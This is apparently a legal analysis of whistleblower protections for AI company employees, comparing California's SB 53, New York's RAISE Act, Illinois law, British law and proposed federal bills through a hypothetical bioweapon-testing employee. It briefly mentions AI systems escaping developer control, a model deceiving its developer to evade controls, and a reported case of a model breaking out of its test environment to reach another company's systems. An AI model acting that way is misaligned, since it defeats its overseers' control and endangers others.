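Her public-policy claim would have been a little stronger, but she would probably have lost. The ban on biological weapons surely expresses a fundamental public policy. But a statute has to describe the forbidden conduct well enough for an employer to recognize the policy, a requirement that defeated the basketball coach's claim in *Carter*, and the ban describes people who make weapons or knowingly help to make them. She could have cited *Green*, the aircraft parts case, but the defective parts in that case were going into aircraft covered by an aviation rule, while the harm in her case depended on a stranger later committing a crime.

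A general duty could have changed the result. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. If the bill had become law, the tester could have reported the release itself as a violation, and Section 1102.5 as it is now written would have protected her.

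The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned releases that created an unreasonable risk. But an amendment repealed that text before it took effect and replaced it with duties that are mostly about disclosure. Employees who might have been able to report a dangerous release as a breach of New York law now have to find a violation such as a false statement or a missing document.

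### The duties in SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, also focuses on disclosure. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care," but the act does not make due care a legal duty.

Two thresholds determine which duties apply. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and similar changes. A large frontier developer is one that also had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

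Many of the duties refer to "catastrophic risk," meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

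A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing these risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments under the framework, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from using models internally.

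Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish a basic report on each new model, including its intended uses and supported languages, but they don't need a framework or summaries of risk assessments.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The term covers four kinds of incident:

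- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

All frontier developers must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks.

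A large frontier developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the state can fine the developer at most $10,000 for retaliating against the employee who reported the violation. The employee can also sue for damages. The act sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, but their employees can still report them, because section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation of a statute, not a penalty for it.

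### The same release after January 2026

If the company released the model in April 2026 instead, the tester's position depends on what else the company did. The table assumes that she has good evidence and reports to a permitted recipient, and that the company is a large frontier developer unless otherwise noted.

| What she reports | Under section 1102.5 in April 2025 | Under section 1102.5 in April 2026 |
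|---|---|---|
| The model helps people make biological weapons, and the company released it | No protection | No protection for that alone |
| The framework ruled out releasing such a model | Not for that reason alone | Protected |
| The company left the test results out of its published summaries | Not for that reason alone | Protected if the test was part of an assessment under the framework |
| The company falsely said the model gave no such help | Protected if the lie broke another law, such as one against deceiving customers | Protected, even at a smaller frontier developer |
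| A model escaped control and injured someone, and 16 days after finding out, the company has told no authority | Doubtful | Protected, even at a smaller frontier developer |
| Someone stole the model's weights, but nobody has been hurt | Doubtful | Not a critical safety incident under the reporting duty |

SB 53 gives employees several new kinds of violation to report, whether or not they work on a safety team. The act expressly preserves the protection of section 1102.5 for every employee who reports a breach of SB 53. A separate clause, covered in the next section, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk even if there has been no breach.

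Under the rule on summaries, a large developer can now break the law by omitting a result as well as by lying about it. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but only as far as necessary, and it normally has to describe and justify the redaction. An employee who had seen the full document could report that the company used "public safety" as an excuse to hide an embarrassing score.

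The incident rules help less in this example because they mostly apply after someone has been hurt. A model's ability to help make a weapon does not count as an incident until the model contributes to actual harm. LawAI notes that an increase in risk is enough only when the incident involves deception by a model. An employee also may not know whether the company has already reported an incident to the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. LawAI observes that this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they file a report.

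Other dangers fall outside the act. LawAI's earlier guide, written when SB 53 was still a bill, gave the example of a model that provides extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. Such explosives are not on the act's list of weapons, so the danger is not a catastrophic risk even if hundreds of people could die. If the company lied about the model's test results, the rule against false statements about catastrophic risk would probably not apply. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out also falls outside the act, however large it is, because the act covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

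Even a tester who finds a biological danger may have no violation of law to report if the company published an accurate summary and promised in its framework only that the chief executive would weigh such results against the benefits of release.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, neither of which is in force yet, use California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed that state's act on July 6, 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

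The table draws on the texts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and SB 53.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
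| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Highest penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower section in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

Employees in New York will have to use the state's general whistleblower law to report a breach of the RAISE Act. The Illinois and California acts each have a section for safety staff, but other employees in those states have to use their state's general law.

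The Illinois duties start at different times, so what an employee there can report will change. From January 2027, an employee could report a false statement about catastrophic risk or an incident that the company kept quiet. A missing framework would not violate Illinois law until 2028. The audit requirements will then create more possible violations, such as hiring an auditor with a financial interest in the company, withholding documents the auditor reasonably needs, or failing to publish the findings within 30 days of receiving the report.

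Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three acts have effectively created a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate them in all three states. But the acts do not give employees a national standard of protection. According to LawAI, California's whistleblower rules cover only employees whose contracts are under California law. A colleague working remotely from Alabama, whose courts rejected the public-policy claim, could see the same breach and have much less protection.

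The different deadlines could leave even a California employee unsure whether the law protects her report. If a model injures someone in February 2027, the company may break New York's 72-hour rule on the fourth day while still having eleven days left under California's. An engineer in San Francisco who complains on the fifth day can report a violation of New York law if the model was developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. But section 1102.5 refers to a "state or federal statute" without specifying which state. Her employer would argue that it means California, so she would be safer waiting until the fifteen days had passed, a delay that the New York deadline is supposed to prevent.

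### Frameworks that promise very little

When a law requires a company to follow its safety framework, employees can report a violation only if the framework commits the company to something. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a "barebones framework" that describes its practices in cursory and general terms. He sees no realistic way under the act to make xAI match the detail its competitors usually provide.

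A tester might find that 14 of 20 beginners could plan a biological attack with her company's model. If the company committed in its framework not to release a model when more than 2 of 20 succeed, she can report a planned release as a breach. If it wrote that it "considers appropriate safeguards in light of test results," her managers only have to show that they considered some. SB 53 therefore only partly addresses Bullock and Arnold's concern about company policies, because a company can still give its employees less to report by writing a vague framework.

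A company can also weaken a strict framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company with a limit of 2 in 20 could raise it to 15 in 20 on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. The tester could argue that the old limit applied until the company published the new one, but after publication she could only dispute whether the justification was honest.

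New York's act may produce better frameworks. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California's requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. An office within New York's Department of Financial Services can also write regulations to implement the act, and employees will be able to report violations of each specific requirement it adds. But Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies as rigorously as the federal government could.

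He is also skeptical of the Illinois audits, because the companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least troublesome. Even a strict auditor would mainly check whether the company had followed the act and its own framework. If the framework requires very little, the company can pass the audit while taking serious risks.

### What happens if Congress overrides state AI laws

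Congress could remove many of these duties by overriding state AI laws. In a December 2025 letter (Transparency International U.S., 2025), whistleblower groups opposed any such measure, saying it would threaten whistleblowers inside AI companies and the state safeguards they had helped win.

Congress could narrow what AI employees can report without changing section 1102.5. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, according to Bullock. The bill exempts generally applicable laws, so section 1102.5, which applies to every industry, would probably survive, but SB 53's duties would not. The tester could still sue over retaliation, but a false summary of her results would no longer violate SB 53, so she would again have to look for a fraud or consumer protection law that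 it violated.

This draft would replace the state duties with similar federal ones, and section 1102.5 covers violations of federal law too. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for frameworks, which might give an employee at a company with a vague framework more to report than now. The effect of an override therefore depends heavily on what Congress replaces the state laws with. The moratorium Congress considered in 2025 would have replaced them with essentially nothing, according to Bullock.

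Even with the federal duties, the draft would stop states from adding their own development rules from 2027 through 2029. If a state wanted to require a particular test after a new danger appeared, it might have to wait, and skipping it would remain legal unless a federal rule required the test. As of July 2026, nobody had formally introduced the bill, and Bullock, who thinks its federal framework is the best yet proposed, opposed it in its current form because it would override too many state laws.

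The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary and creates no legal duty by itself. If a company promised the White House that it would hire an outside auditor and never did, an employee who reported only the broken promise would not be reporting a violation of law. But from 2028, a large developer that failed to hire an outside auditor would violate the Illinois act.

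An employee could have more to report if the company lied about keeping its promise. A false claim that an auditor had approved the company's defenses against biological misuse might violate SB 53's rule on misleading statements. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal guidance on incident reporting that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own rules. A developer may then follow that guidance instead, but if it does so and falls short, it violates SB 53, and any employee in California can report the violation under section 1102.5.

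## Laws that protect warnings of danger without a breach

A few laws protect an employee who reports a serious danger that breaks no rule. Britain has had this protection since 1999, New York since 2022 and Illinois since 2025. SB 53 brought a much narrower form to California's AI companies in January 2026, and members of Congress have proposed several national versions.

### Two requirements that New York dropped

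New York passed its whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, in 1984, a year after *Murphy*. It originally protected an employee who reported a breach of a law, rule or regulation, but only if the "violation creates and presents a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. In *Remba v. Federation Employment and Guidance Service* (1990), the state's highest court ruled against an employee who had reported fraudulent billing, because the fraud did not threaten anyone's health or safety.

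In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), the same court held that an employee also had to prove an actual violation, and that a reasonable belief in one was not enough. Frank Bordell worked at a nuclear laboratory that General Electric ran, and said the company had dismissed him for reporting that workers might have been exposed to too much radiation. Under the ruling, an employee with good evidence of a danger also had to be right about the law.

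An amendment that took effect in January 2022 removed both requirements. Section 740 now covers a practice that the employee reasonably believes is illegal, or one that the employee "reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." Remba could now rely on the first provision, and Bordell could rely on the second if his belief was reasonable. The amendment also extended the law to former employees and many independent contractors.

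A New York worker must usually make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before reporting to a public body, with exceptions that include an imminent and serious danger to the public. The tester who reports that her company has released a model that helps people make biological weapons would probably have a claim in New York even if the release was legal.

It is less clear how many people a danger must threaten. LawAI reads the New York law as covering significant harm to even one person. But under the old version, courts sometimes rejected reports about the treatment of a single patient because the public at large was not in danger, and employers will probably still cite those decisions. The number shouldn't matter much when the danger comes from a model that anyone can use.

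### Illinois and Britain

Until January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act protected reports to the government only if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that a law had been broken. It now also covers reports of a practice that the employee believes in good faith "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety." Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only exception to the general rule that states protect reports of illegality, but Illinois is now an exception too.

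The Illinois act is unusual in requiring only a good-faith belief, so a worker who sincerely but unreasonably overestimates a danger may have a claim there but not in New York. The biological-weapons tester would be protected in Illinois if she sincerely believed that the danger was substantial and specific. Workers who refuse an order must still believe that obeying it would break a law. An engineer in Chicago may therefore report a dangerous release but has no right under the act to refuse to work on it just because it is dangerous.

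In Britain, section 43B of the Employment Rights Act lists danger separately from crimes and breaches of legal obligations. The danger category covers information that points to a past, present or likely danger to "the health or safety of any individual." That individual can be the worker making the report. In *Fincham v HM Prison Service* (2002), the Employment Appeal Tribunal thought a prison officer's complaint that she was under pressure and stress was plainly a statement about danger to her health. Since 2013, a worker has also had to reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest, which excludes many purely personal complaints.

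British tribunals have read "likely" as more probable than not, but a worker who fears an improbable disaster has to show only that danger is likely, not that injury is. A gas leak in an apartment building endangers the tenants even if nobody is likely to light a match. On that reading, the tester would be protected in Britain if she reasonably believed that the release put people in danger and that reporting it was in the public interest. British law matters to the industry because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

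Nobody seems to have published separate figures for whistleblower claims about lawful dangers in any of these places. Even a clear rise in New York claims after 2022 would be hard to interpret, because the same amendment dropped the need for an actual violation, let contractors sue and doubled the time limit for suing to two years. The worry that laws protecting warnings of lawful dangers attract mostly weak reports therefore remains untested, although Britain has had such a law for more than 25 years without repealing it.

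### Who can use SB 53's danger clause

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code (reprinted by FindLaw). The section forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety." The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but does not need to believe anyone has broken a law.

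A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose three people at a company read a memo about a frightening test result. The biologist who ran the test is covered. A security engineer who guards the model's weights probably is too, since a theft of weights that leads to injury is a critical safety incident. A salesman who was copied on the memo by mistake is not covered.

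LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but notes that a court could limit it to members of a safety team or even to those who work on catastrophic risks. The section does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. It also applies only to frontier developers. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two from public information, OpenAI and xAI. The number has probably grown since then as companies have trained larger models.

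### What counts as a catastrophic danger

The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, so SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, applies to these reports too. This threshold depends much more on how bad the outcome would be than on how likely it is.

A 2 percent chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people would count if a court considered 2 percent "material," but a near-certain accident that would kill or injure 40 people would not. Employees can rarely predict casualties this precisely, and LawAI worries that the uncertainty will discourage them from reporting.

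The words "single incident" could exclude very large numbers of deaths. Suppose a model teaches twenty strangers to make nerve gas, and each kills ten people in a separate attack. The model has contributed to 200 deaths, but no incident has killed more than ten people. An employee who foresaw this pattern would have trouble meeting the definition, though she could argue that any one of the attackers might have killed more.

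The property threshold may be of little use to whistleblowers. An unsupervised model that could erase $3 billion worth of business records would pose a catastrophic risk under the definition, but section 1107.1 also requires a danger to public health or safety, and losing the records might not qualify.

The definition excludes the risk from information that a model provides if a substantially similar version is already publicly accessible from another source, so a developer could also argue that its model only repeated what was in a textbook. The tester's best answer would be a test showing that beginners do much better with the model than with a search engine.

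### Where a covered employee can report

Section 1107.1 protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. This list is narrower than the one in section 1102.5, which includes any government agency. It leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' own incident reports, so an employee who warned that office about a danger that broke no law might have no claim. Section 1107.1 protects the biological-weapons tester if she has a covered job and tells her manager, the attorney general or a federal authority.

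Large frontier developers must also offer covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any who are accused in the report.

An employee may use this channel with only a good-faith belief that there is a danger, but section 1107.1 forbids retaliation only if the employee had reasonable cause. LawAI points out that someone could use the channel properly, have her identity exposed, lose her job and have no claim under the section. A junior tester who sees one strange result, for example, would be safer checking whether the equipment was faulty before reporting it, although the company presumably wants to hear about it sooner.

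An employee who qualifies has fairly strong rights in court. The company bears the same heavy burden of proof as under section 1102.5. She can ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. Temporary orders matter because a trial may come long after the model's release.

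### Criticism of the late changes

Earlier versions of SB 53 also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Gantt quotes a critic who complained that the final act leaves out consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly address these risks.

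The requirement of reasonable cause already excludes uninformed reports, so the law doesn't need to protect only safety staff on the ground that they are best placed to judge the danger. If the salesman has read the biologist's memo, he has good evidence whatever his job. The casualty threshold is easier to defend because it spares companies from lawsuits over minor flaws, but 50 is a high number for a law meant to encourage early warnings.

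Even critics of the clause generally accept that it is an improvement. Before 2026, no California statute protected employees of AI companies who reported a catastrophic danger that was legal.

### Grassley's bill

The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would protect reports of an "AI violation," which the bill defines to include breaches of federal law related to AI as well as "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

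The bill has no casualty threshold or list of qualifying disasters. Gantt gives the example of an employee who reveals that a model makes users emotionally attached to it and contributes to psychotic episodes. This would probably not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it could well be a substantial and specific danger to public health.

Sayidali and colleagues discuss an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this might have struggled to predict 51 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under Grassley's bill, she would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company was not addressing it properly.

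The bill also protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability," meaning a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. It would protect an engineer who reports that dozens of people share one password to the server holding the model's weights, even if the arrangement breaks no law and no one has stolen anything.

It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague whom they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. A worker who wins would get their job back and double back pay, and the company could not use an arbitration agreement to keep the case out of court.

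*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025) describes the bill as a response to severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage AI employees from speaking to the government. LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature.

### The trouble with "failure to appropriately respond"

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete "failure to appropriately respond" and simply protect reports of danger, as the law for federal employees does. They argue that the phrase makes a whistleblower show both that there was a danger and that the company responded badly to it. The company could call almost any response appropriate, such as a meeting or a new warning label.

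Their objection is a little overstated, because the worker would need only a reasonable belief on both points. But the phrase creates a more basic problem for the first person to notice a danger. If a tester discovers on Monday that a model can help people make a biological weapon and tells her manager that afternoon, the company has not yet failed to respond. If it fires her on Tuesday, its lawyers could say that she had reported a danger but not a failure to respond to it. She could answer that the company should have found the problem sooner, but she shouldn't need that argument. The bill would protect her if she reasonably believed that releasing the model was an inappropriate response to the danger.

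The bill has other gaps. It covers violations of federal law but not state law, so a worker who reports a breach of SB 53 would be protected only if the same facts also showed a federal breach or a danger. It doesn't protect a worker who refuses an illegal order. It probably leaves out researchers at independent testing organizations that work with an AI company unpaid, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker.

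The bill also does not say whether "back pay" includes shares in the company. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If a court left out the equity, an engineer's back pay could fall by roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year before doubling. Gitau and colleagues recommend naming equity in the bill and fining companies up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, compared with California's $10,000.

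The bill has made little progress on its own. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, listed no later action. The House version, introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, went to the Committee on Education and Workforce, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes one of them first.

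In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Like Grassley's bill, the amendment covers a "substantial and specific" danger. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the idea its best chance of a vote. They also say it added protection for contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covered them. The biological-weapons tester would have much the same claim under the amendment as under Grassley's bill.

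### A federal draft without danger

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes a whistleblower section with the same double back pay as Grassley's bill, but only for people who report a violation of federal AI law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers violations of federal law "related to the development, deployment, or operation of artificial intelligence." The biological-weapons tester would have no claim under the draft unless she reasonably believed that the release broke a federal law.

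DLA Piper lists Obernolte's own whistleblower bill among those the draft incorporates. The sponsors therefore seem to have started with a text that protected reports of danger and removed that protection. They may have had to remove it to compromise, though neither the summary nor DLA Piper gives a reason.

| | SB 53, section 1107.1 | Grassley's bill | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
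| Status | In force since January 2026 | Sent to committee in May 2025 | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Who can report | Safety staff at frontier developers | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Employees and contractors |
| Legal but dangerous conduct | Only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk | Yes, if the response to the danger is inappropriate | No |
| Weak security for advanced models | Only if it creates such a danger or breaks SB 53 | Yes | Only if it breaks federal law |
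| Violations of law | SB 53 | Federal law related to AI | Federal law related to AI |

Bullock calls the lack of protection for reports of danger a serious defect. He argues that the section adds little because state laws, including California's, already protect people who report violations. This is true for most employees in California, but the section would extend protection to contractors there. Trahan's office signaled that it might be willing to change the section.

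The draft could even have left some Californians worse off. If a court had decided that the draft's override of state laws on AI development included section 1107.1, safety staff would have lost their right to report a catastrophic danger, with no federal replacement. They could have argued that the section regulates employment rather than development, but a court would have had to agree.

Another House bill, from Representative Ted Lieu, would protect people who report AI safety risks as well as violations, according to his office's *AI bill would crack down deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*.

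### The later federal bills

Obernolte and Trahan followed their draft with the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill contains no whistleblower protection, although it would create a confidential way for members of the public to report incidents. An employee such as the biological-weapons tester could use it to tell the government about a danger, but this version of the bill would not stop the company from firing her for doing so.

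The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could still help employees indirectly, because section 1102.5 covers violations of federal law. The bill counts any theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one gets hurt. If a company failed to make a report that the act required, a California employee could report that failure as a violation. Under SB 53, she would usually have to wait until the theft had led to death or injury.

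Trahan has since released a revised FRONTIER Act, and two competing proposals have appeared. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the sponsors then released a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.

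Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills the next day in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's section 1107.1 would survive. Neither their comparison nor the announcement from Jacobs's office mentions whistleblowers. The bills may still protect employees, but that has not been a selling point.

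The SAFE AI Act could make the issue less important by requiring models to meet government safety standards. If a standard limited how much help a model could give with biological weapons, releasing a model that exceeded the limit would break federal law. The tester could then use section 1102.5 without any new whistleblower protection. But most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, and an employee who discovered a danger that the standards had missed would still have no violation to report.

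### Trade secrets

A law that stops a company from firing an employee doesn't necessarily stop the company from suing her. A test result or a method for getting around a model's safeguards can be a trade secret. The federal immunity for confidential reports to the government, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), prevents claims under both federal and state trade secret law, but the report must be "solely" about a "suspected violation of law."

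Danger-based laws do not change those words. Suppose a tester in New York gives a state agency the full record of her biological-weapons test because the results are alarming, although she thinks the release is legal. New York law forbids the company from firing her for it, but the immunity doesn't apply, so the company could try to sue her for disclosing its secrets. She might reply that the lawsuit is retaliation or that it violates public policy. Both arguments are reasonable, but few people would want to litigate them against a large company.

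Grassley's bill could make the problem worse, because it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. A company could argue that disclosing a trade secret without immunity is unlawful and so unprotected. The bill prevents companies from using contracts to take away a worker's rights, which should defeat an argument based on a nondisclosure agreement, but trade secret law applies even without a contract.

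Until Congress changes the immunity, an employee can reduce the risk by reporting inside the company first, or by describing the danger to an agency without the technical details. She can also ask a lawyer whether the facts suggest a violation, since the immunity requires only a suspected one. Even then, the word "solely" might exclude her if her main purpose is to warn people. Congress could solve most of these problems by adding "or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" after "violation of law."

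### Agencies without the power to act

An agency that learns of a danger that breaks no law may not be able to do anything about it. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior. If the biological-weapons tester reports to the attorney general and the office believes the report, it can question the company and investigate whether it has broken SB 53, but if the company has complied, the model may stay on sale.

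Governments sometimes use a law written for another purpose. According to Bullock, the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, after concerns about its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In practice, this meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock thinks the government was caught by surprise and relied on powers that may have been legally questionable. Earlier reports from employees might have given officials more time to choose a better response.

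A report can be useful even to an agency with no such power. Officials can press the company to fix the problem, warn other agencies, or tell legislators that the law has a gap, as with the collapsing pool cover that no legislature had heard of. Ganz and Koch nevertheless argue that an agency able to act on reports matters as much as protection for the people who make them. They also want agencies that receive reports about AI to have technical experts, since an official who can't interpret a test result will struggle to decide whether it is urgent.

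The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary, almost immediately after the bill became law, issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model. If Congress passed it without protecting reports of danger, the government could stop a lawful release, but many of the employees who knew why it should be stopped would still risk their jobs by saying so.

When an agency can't or won't act, an employee may want to tell the public. Gitau and colleagues recommend protecting employees who do so if other reports have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch, who also worked on that proposal, advise against including this protection in American laws because they consider it unprecedented there. But the 1980 asbestos statute protects school employees who take their information to the public, and Robert MacLean won his case after telling a reporter about the air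 marshals. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill lists the press as a recipient, though under Grassley's bill an employee whom regulators had ignored could go to any member of Congress.
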